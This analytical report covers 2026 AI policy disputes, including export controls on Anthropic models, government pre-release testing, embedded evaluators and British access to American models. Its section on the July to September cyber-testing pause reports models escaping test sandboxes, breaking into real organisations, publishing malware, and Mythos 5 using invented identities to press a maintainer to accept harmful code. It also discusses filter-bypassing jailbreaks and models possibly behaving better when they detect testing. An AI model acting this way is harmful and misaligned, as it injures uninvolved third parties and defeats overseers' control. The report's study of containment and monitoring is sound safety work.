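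David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said that Amodei had refused to cooperate and that the government had acted reluctantly. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic called the action a misunderstanding. At least one of its complaints was fair, because a company can hardly fix a fault that the order does not describe. But Anthropic knew something about the fault, because Amazon had reported the technique to it and it had reviewed a demonstration by Friday evening.

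### How dangerous was the flaw?

Anthropic later tested whether weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same flaws as Fable 5, and all eight models it tried on the single exploit could reproduce it. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic published the results itself while trying to justify its product, and neither the NSA nor Amazon has published a competing analysis.

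Officials may have worried less about the particular flaws than about what else the technique could unlock. Fable's filters were the main barrier between the public and Mythos's abilities, so a way around them might matter even if the first result was harmless. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and that no developer could make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt all new releases.

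An export licence is also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because criminals in the United States can use the jailbreak too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes another worry that a licence suits better, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Semafor relied on anonymous sources, but its account is more plausible because Lutnick referred in later negotiations to "diversion risks", the danger of a technology reaching people who should not have it.

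### The end of the controls

Talks on Monday 15 June ended without a deal (*Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*). On 18 June members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about what they called a significant new use of export-control powers (letter reproduced in Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other officials while Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks said Amodei's absence helped to reduce friction (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

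On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. In his letter, he credited the company with "significant progress" and noted its commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain that phrase. He kept the right to change the list of approved users at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for four more days.

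Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government over which other partners, particularly foreign ones, would get Mythos 5.

Anthropic's firmest change was to train a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also stops more harmless requests from customers during ordinary programming. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

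That last claim is awkward for the Commerce Department because, if it is true, the department shut down a product whose safeguards its own testing centre rated highly. But the public has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and the centre had been told to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI may also have formed its view of the old safeguards after 12 June, too late to influence the decision.

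### Was more testing a condition?

Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. These commitments do not explicitly include pre-release testing, although the standards for later models could cover it.

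Anthropic went further in its own announcement. It promised designated government partners "expanded early access" to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release. It also promised technical staff to work beside the testers, computing power for government research, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. The company described this as a mix of existing work and new proposals.

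On the public evidence, more testing was part of the settlement, but it is unclear whether Commerce demanded it. Anthropic may have volunteered it to win the release of Fable 5, or may have already been planning it as part of its work on the June order. The difference matters for future disputes because Commerce could enforce a condition by restoring the controls, whereas a voluntary promise depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Lutnick's reserved powers make this difference less sharp, because a company that knows the controls can return has a reason to keep even its voluntary promises.

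### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month, starting before the action against Anthropic. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model to only about 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The export controls may explain why OpenAI accepted these limits, but not why it began showing the model to the government, since it did so before they were imposed.

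The company complied but objected publicly. It did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", but thought it was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" (Fortune (2026)). It asked for a "repeatable process" for later models. Anthropic wanted something similar and also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law.

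The limits on GPT-5.6 ended on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day. A White House official denied clearing it. "No such permission is required or granted", the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". That was correct about the June order, but it was hard to take seriously as a description of OpenAI's position, because two weeks before the limited release the government had shown what it could do under a different law.

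### What a delay might cost

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into an index of model capabilities. In 2026, it found that the lead on this index lasted a median of about 49 days. Dividing the length of a delay in days by 49 gives a rough estimate of the share of a typical lead it would use up.

| Delay | Days | Share of a 49-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | 13 | 27% |
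| Review that some industry officials wanted | 14 | 29% |
| Controls on Fable 5 | 18 | 37% |
| Maximum review under the June order | 30 | 61% |
| Maximum review under the May draft | 90 | 184% |

The last row helps explain why companies fought the May draft. A model delayed by 90 days could easily be out of date before its first customer used it.

These percentages are only an illustration, because leads vary in length and a company's revenue is not proportional to its days at the top of an index. A delay before launch may also postpone a lead without shortening it. If every rival goes through the same 30-day review, they all launch later and their order may not change. A company is harmed when it has to wait and its competitor does not, which is why both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted common rules. The review also lasts at most 30 days and may overlap with tests the company would have run anyway.

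The figures for the two real cases are not quite comparable either. OpenAI had some customers throughout its 13 days, while Anthropic lost a product that people were already using and had to send those users to an older model or lose them to a competitor.

The August framework may set AI companies back more than this calculation suggests, because they use their unreleased models to write code and do research. If the reported limits on staff access are strict, a review would slow a company's work on its next model as well as delay the sale of the one under review.

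### Pressure and candour

The controls got results quickly. On 12 June Amodei would not commit to withdrawing Fable 5, but 18 days later Anthropic had a new filter and had published a list of promises to the government. An official could reasonably conclude that pressure gets a developer to cooperate again.

Anthropic was already cooperating with government testing when the export controls began. The US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, and the company's agreement with CAISI was about five weeks old. The dispute was over whether to withdraw a product, so the settlement restored sales rather than testing. The pressure may have led Anthropic to promise wider access to later models, but the government will not have that access until Anthropic hands them over.

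The government also had reasons to settle. The shutdown took Mythos 5 away from the people using Mythos models to defend computer networks, and European officials complained about their dependence on decisions in Washington. Several outlets suggested that criticism from industry and fear of foreign competition influenced the reversal, although The Next Web notes that this is analysis, not an official explanation.

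A developer could instead conclude that showing a model to the government puts its release at risk. Fable 5 is weak evidence for this, because the government acted after the launch, on a finding by Amazon. Nothing suggests that the earlier government tests caused the trouble, though they didn't protect Anthropic from it. GPT-5.6 is better evidence, because OpenAI showed the model early and voluntarily and then had to limit its release for 13 days.

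No developer is known to have begun keeping its models away from the government because of the controls, as some should have if they had drawn that lesson. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most reason for resentment, both accepted the August framework, and OpenAI submitted its next major model, Astra, for review by early September. The most likely reason is that hiding a model would not have helped. Fable 5 was already on sale when the government acted, and a rival, a customer or a supplier can report a flaw at any time. A company that surprises officials after launch risks losing a product that customers depend on, so developers may prefer a delay before launch.

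This makes it hard to tell cooperation from fear. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with a scheme that is supposed to be voluntary. Attendance at a White House meeting is a poor measure of compliance, because a wary developer can take part and still hand over its model late, answer only the questions testers ask, or leave out an unflattering internal result. Testers would have trouble noticing, and under the August framework the public would have no way to find out.

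## July to September 2026: the pause in outside cyber testing

In July 2026 Anthropic stopped cyber tests of its models on its own initiative, after finding signs that some of them had reached the internet during testing. The next day it established that they had broken into real organisations. Anthropic could describe the fault that led it to stop, and it resumed within six weeks, after changing how it and its outside testers contain a model. Days after the halt began, Britain's AISI had its own accident with an Anthropic model and took longer to recover.

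### How models under test reached real organisations

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments supplied by Irregular, a private testing firm.

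Each exercise required the model to break into a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published malware that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it worked out that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed nothing. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search.

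At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since the prompts had given them false information. It largely withdrew that view in its September assessment. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Closing the connection would have prevented the break-ins but left the model reckless, so anyone who tests such a model with its safeguards off has to assume that it may attack any system it can reach.

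### Did the halt cover government testers?

Anthropic wrote in its July post that it had stopped "all cyber evaluations" on 23 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a narrower halt in which the company paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models and, briefly, its internal ones. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) repeats the narrower version. Neither of Anthropic's posts mentions AISI or CAISI in connection with the halt.

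The July wording conflicts with the dates given by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI says its agents, most of them running on Mythos 5, acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI was therefore still testing an Anthropic model, with the cyber filters off, at least two days after Anthropic had supposedly stopped all such tests.

The August wording removes most of the conflict, because Mythos 5 was no longer a pre-release model. Anthropic had launched it in June, and selected partners were using it. AISI was running seven models to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks, with an existing one, not to test a model before release. Anthropic most likely stopped its own cyber tests and outside tests of unreleased models, but didn't change AISI's access to Mythos 5.

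It is also possible that Anthropic meant to stop everything but had not yet told everyone. It notified Irregular, whose environments were at the centre of the problem, only on 27 July, three days after it learned the full set of three incidents. A warning to AISI on 24 July might have led the institute to cut off its agents' internet access before they did anything wrong, but neither Anthropic's July post nor AISI's August account mentions such a warning.

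The phrase "external cyber evaluations" is broad enough to include tests of unreleased models by both national institutes. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic interrupted a test by either one.

### AISI's accident

On the morning of 28 July, a security alert showed that data was leaving one of AISI's testing systems. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs in the exercise. They counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found no resulting harm but called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour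 towards a real person without specific instructions.

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. That is 21 per cent of Mythos 5's 43 runs, against 3 per cent (one of 35) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is probably less meaningful than it looks, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere.

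The AI Security Institute accepted part of the blame. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with these models. It had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Nobody was monitoring the runs with purpose-built tools, so the activity continued for up to three days before a general security alarm exposed it. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, but some agents went out of bounds even with the right instructions.

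Britain's AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about nine weeks. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that the institute could resume most of its testing that week, after several of its teams had worked on security with the National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic had reopened outside testing by 31 August, so throughout September it was AISI rather than Anthropic that was not ready for the riskiest tests.

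### Containment as the condition for resuming

Anthropic did not give the date on which outside tests resumed, only that they had done so by 31 August. The pause therefore lasted at most 39 days. (Reuters gave its length as "several weeks", but Anthropic used that phrase for a separate pause in some of its training.)

During the pause, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a model's action if the model tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly obtains internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also scanned its recent internal tests. It found no model that had broken out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which a test runs, though models had used several configuration errors. It moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation.

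It then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By September it was calling these requirements that partners must meet before running such a model. AISI had announced its own changes on 4 August, and the two lists are close:

| Subject | What Anthropic asks of outside testers | What AISI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None by default, with a check before every evaluation | Only with an active justification, and under fine-grained controls |
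| Monitoring | Continuous, with a human alert and an end to the run if the model leaves its scope | Real-time, able to flag or block actions |
| Task design | Confirmation that the task is solvable in principle, and a prompt that states what is off limits | Extra checks that staff have specified the task correctly and that the intended route works |
| Containment | Supervised attempts by the model to escape before the evaluation | Designs that assume a model may exceed its remit |

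Testers can meet conditions like these through engineering work, so this break is much easier to repair than the one with the Pentagon. The conditions are also reasonable, because the people at risk from a badly contained test have not agreed to take part in it. OpenAI took a similar step in August, promising its outside testers recommendations for evaluating its more advanced models safely, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*.

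The conditions make tests less realistic, though. AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and a test in a sealed network may miss abilities that depend on finding tools or information online. Anthropic allows exceptions, but for unreleased models it wants to work with the tester to determine whether "we can reliably detect and halt runs" that go out of scope. If that means Anthropic watching the runs, it would conflict with AISI's wish that developers not log its queries.

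Anthropic has not published a list of the testers that accepted its terms or explained how it checks that they comply. The only evidence of its return to outside testing is therefore its own statement. Results from a named government tester on a new Anthropic model would be better evidence. AISI's main cyber publication since then, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), covers only OpenAI's models, although AISI expects to test other laboratories' models in future.

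### Whether candour helps a testing body

The software developer Simon Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". A company deciding whether to give AISI a model without safeguards could fairly see that as evidence against the institute's competence, especially because AISI publishes guidelines on sandboxing.

But the accident itself caused that damage, and AISI probably could not have hidden it for long. The agents had left traces on GitHub, a public website where programmers share code, and AISI had to warn the site and the people the agents had contacted. AISI therefore deserves only moderate credit for disclosing that the accident had happened. It deserves more for admitting to the faulty prompts and the outdated judgement about internet access, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. It was less frank when it called the episode "precisely the kind of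 behaviour AISI exists to uncover", because the exercise was meant to compare two cyber ranges and an alarm for something else revealed the problem.

Other organisations besides AISI also disclosed lapses. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed similar incidents on the same day. Within days Meta acknowledged one too, and a research firm reported another involving the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no sign of such behaviour in a first scan of its own tests. But METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. When so many organisations are admitting to lapses, people would question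 how hard a tester had looked if it reported none.

OpenAI's behaviour since August suggests that the admission did AISI little harm. The December tests used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards disabled, the same kind of access that had gone wrong in July. (Anthropic later withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but that was part of the dispute over British access to American models.) Both Astra models took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI disclosed another configuration error, which had given the models an easier start than it intended. The disclosure lets readers discount the result somewhat, and it shows that AISI was still making mistakes in setting up its ranges.

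Being open about its own faults also puts AISI in a better position to disagree with a developer. In October it published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Anthropic had credited changes in training. The other explanation is that newer models are better at noticing when they are being tested, which would make the improvement much less reassuring. AISI did not accept Anthropic's explanation, even though it depends on the company's consent and so had a motive to agree.

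### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. The July incidents gave good reason for the idea, because Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave so badly, and an outsider who gets a finished model for a week is unlikely to do better.

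By late November the two companies had named five organisations between them:

| Developer | Evaluator | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture, a consultancy, through its AI business Faculty | Employee-like access, paid for by Anthropic |
| Anthropic | METR | Employee-level access for a team of six |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developer |
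| OpenAI | METR | A study of misbehaviour in one large training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks, studying the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's agreements, signed on 16 November, fall short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that they get short pilots, no access to the company's internal messaging and limits on whom they may talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but it cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

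OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers around the start of October. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Either way, other employees now have reason to be guarded with evaluators, and embedded evaluation depends on staff speaking freely.

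Anthropic's terms are closer to its pledge. METR's separate agreement to investigate the break-ins runs for an initial eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information. The choice of Accenture is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and that a group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. The size of METR's team is also a problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

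METR has helped to document OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, is investigating Anthropic's incidents and has access inside both companies. AISI also wants it to review the British accident. If METR made a serious mistake, or became reluctant to offend the companies that let it in, few others would have the access to notice.

None of the five embedded evaluators is a government body. Governments will learn what they find mainly from what their contracts allow them to publish, unless the companies agree to share more. AISI and CAISI could add their classified knowledge, and because they are publicly funded, they would avoid the conflict of interest of being paid by the company they examine. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as lopsided because no uniform rules govern it. The same is true of the public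 institutes' relationship with developers, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced an embedded role for them.

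## September to December 2026: Britain's early access to American models

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved American organisations without having given it to AISI. Anthropic described the model as its most advanced for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The same week OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The White House dropped the request in October. AISI had no public dispute with either developer, so British ministers had to restore its access through the American government.

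### One model withheld, another tested

The Financial Times first reported the story about a week after the launch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic gave comparable American organisations access and did not explain why it had left AISI out. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the decision caused concern in AISI and Whitehall. A British government source feared that the institute would stop getting the newest models altogether, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the FT report.

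Developers had already kept Claude 3 (in 2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (in 2025) from AISI before launch, although the Financial Times called this the first time it had happened with a major model. In 2024 Anthropic had blamed the practical difficulty of testing before launch, but that explanation would have been hard to defend in September 2026, because the company had been working closely with AISI all spring. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had Mythos and Fable before their release (Parallel Parliament).

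IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* wrongly dates the launch of Mythos 5 to April. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. The model it announced on 7 April was Mythos Preview, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second, harder simulation, in three of ten attempts (AISI).

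In response to the news about Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. That release began on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, likewise wrote that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint.

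This is a fair defence if AISI's job is to track how fast AI is advancing, since one leading model can stand in for another, but a poor one if the job is to find faults in a particular product. Each developer builds its own safeguards, so testing Astra could not show how well the safeguards left on Mythos 5.1 worked after Anthropic had relaxed them for approved users.

### The request from the White House

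Politico's report, published on 24 September, identified ONCD, the White House's cyber office, as the source of the request, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, but an unnamed senior American official defended the policy to Politico. The two officials' statements leave little reason to doubt that ONCD made the request.

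The news was awkward for Andy Burnham, the prime minister, who had met President Trump in New York two days earlier and was using the UN General Assembly to propose a leading role for AISI in international AI safety. The request was also hard to reconcile with an April 2024 agreement between the two countries' institutes to test models jointly and share access to them (AISI). British officials played down the request's effect, Business Standard reports.

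One of the two reasons the American official gave Politico was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners. Letting defenders at home go first makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws gives its holder a head start. But the argument applies better to customers than to a small allied institute that tests models for the same dangers. AISI's accident in July, when agents running on Mythos 5 acted against real people, would have been a stronger reason for caution, but nothing public suggests that American officials raised it.

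The official's other reason was that the developers are American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy, and AISI had received Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. The official's claim could still be true if the policy was that the US government sees models first. The US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and OpenAI had submitted Astra for American review. The executive order of June also lets the government see a model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" do.

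If that is what ONCD meant, AISI could still have tested a model before release, but only between the end of the American review and the launch. Developers in close competition have little reason to leave time between the two.

It is unclear how many models the request affected. On 22 September Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) took the request to cover all three and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had kept from AISI in a month. Neither company confirmed this, and Stan and Mint name only Mythos 5.1 as withheld.

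### Why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic may have decided for its own reasons not to give AISI the model, or it may have been following the government's request. AISI may also have been excluded because the release was limited to American organisations. What Britain should do depends on the reason, because AISI can try to reassure a reluctant company but has little influence over the White House.

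The argument that Anthropic made a free choice is weak. Its most likely motive would have been the July accident, after which AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests and did not resume most of its testing until October. Anthropic was also asking outside testers to accept new containment rules. But OpenAI let AISI test Astra during the same weeks, so the institute could do at least some pre-release work. Anthropic was not avoiding all foreign public bodies either, since The Next Web reports that it gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, in early September.

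The limited release is the best-documented explanation because both sides gave it. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 in its launch announcement as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". De Zoete told MPs in a letter, according to The Indian Express, that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model. By this explanation, the company did not single out AISI.

But a limit on customers does not have to apply to testers. AISI had examined Fable 5 before any customer could use it. The explanation also does not identify who set the limit. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access at home and abroad, which suggests that it could not do so alone. It had been consulting the government about foreign partners for Mythos 5 since the June export controls, so officials probably influenced access to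 Mythos 5.1 from the start.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the request led Anthropic to withhold the model, while Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. According to Minval Politika, some Whitehall officials had suspected an American request when the story first broke but had no confirmation. None of these accounts says when ONCD made the request. If it came after 1 September, it cannot explain the original decision, although it could explain why AISI still lacked the model weeks later.

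Anthropic and the government most likely agreed on an American-only release and made no exception for AISI. Anthropic's view of the institute probably mattered little. The company was legally free to refuse, because the government had made a request, not an order, and the Commerce Department had lifted its controls on 30 June. But the department had just taken two of Anthropic's products off the market, and the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Few companies in that position would have defied the White House for the sake of a foreign testing body.

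### The reversal of October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. American developers could now give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the change in a speech in London the next day. The change came less than three weeks after Politico's report.

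The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. NDTV Profit reported that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. Neither account explains why the Americans gave way or what they got in return. Reuters saw the decision as part of a softer line on international AI safety, and noted that Trump's new AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents. ONCD had asked the companies to wait for American tests, so another possible explanation is that the tests of September's models were over by October.

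The public evidence for the reversal comes almost entirely from the British side. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters. Neither government has published any terms, so outsiders do not know whether American testers still go first, whether the permission covers models with their safeguards off, or whether officials can withdraw it for a particular model. When a journalist asked Narayan how durable the permission was, he did not claim that it would last and replied with his remark about relying on "someone else's technology", though he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation.

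### From permission to access

The reversal allowed developers to cooperate but did not require them to. Narayan gave some evidence that they were cooperating when he told his audience that AISI was evaluating the latest models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". Argon was the only model he named, and it is weak evidence of the reversal's effect because Politico had not reported any request to Google. Google announced Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026), and AISI may have received it only after that announcement.

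OpenAI's next model is better evidence. From 10 to 13 November, AISI had an unreleased copy of GPT-6.2 Astra to test without its cyber safeguards, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI launched the model about five days later, and AISI published its results on 1 December, all within two months of the reversal. This may not strictly be a return, since there is no confirmation that OpenAI had withheld any model.

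Anthropic certainly withheld a model, and it is unclear whether it has since resumed testing with AISI. AISI's blog carried no evaluation of a new Anthropic model in the six weeks after Narayan's speech. Its only post about Anthropic's models in that time, on 23 October, dealt with Mythos 5 and the July accident. AISI does not publish all its tests, so Anthropic may have resumed without an announcement. The system cards for Anthropic's models since October are the most likely place to find confirmation.

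| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, to selected partners | Yes | Parallel Parliament |
| GPT-5.5 | By early May | Tested, but timing unconfirmed | AISI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes | Parallel Parliament |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, to selected partners | Probably | Parallel Parliament |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June to about 20 partners, 9 July broadly | Unconfirmed | None |
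| Claude Opus 5 | July | Unconfirmed | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Unconfirmed | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to US organisations | No | The Indian Express |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | Yes | Mint |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unconfirmed, though reported as withheld | Kelly |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unconfirmed | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September | In testing by 12 October, timing unconfirmed | The Indian Express |
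| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 18 November | Yes | Constantin |

"Unconfirmed" means that neither AISI nor a minister is known to have said publicly that the institute had the model before release, though the developer's system card may still name AISI. Mythos 5 is marked "probably" because the minister who spoke to the Lords in June did not say which Mythos model he meant. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 run on the same underlying model, so testing one shows most of what the other can do.

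Firm evidence shows that AISI had pre-release access to four of these models and did not have it for one. For most of the others, outsiders cannot verify access and must rely on the government's general statement that developers provide models before deployment.

### The study of 1 December

The results AISI published in December came from its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the American firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that, unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for the models to find, because AISI wanted to learn whether a model could find a way through by itself.

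Each model started without a login on a machine connected to the network. It had to take control of the research department's computers by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. Help Net Security notes that AISI gave the models only this goal. The network had separate systems for corporate work, management and research. It encrypted or signed its internal traffic, and each machine ran software to detect attacks.

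| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. With so few runs, even 12 successes out of 12 would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true success rate of about 78 per cent, if the runs were independent. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released broadly only in July, is too large to be luck. AISI also saw the two newer models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges.

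Several of the limits that AISI stated made the task easier than a real attack:

- The models' cyber safeguards were off.
- The network had no human security team and nobody to respond to an alarm.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and kept everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services.

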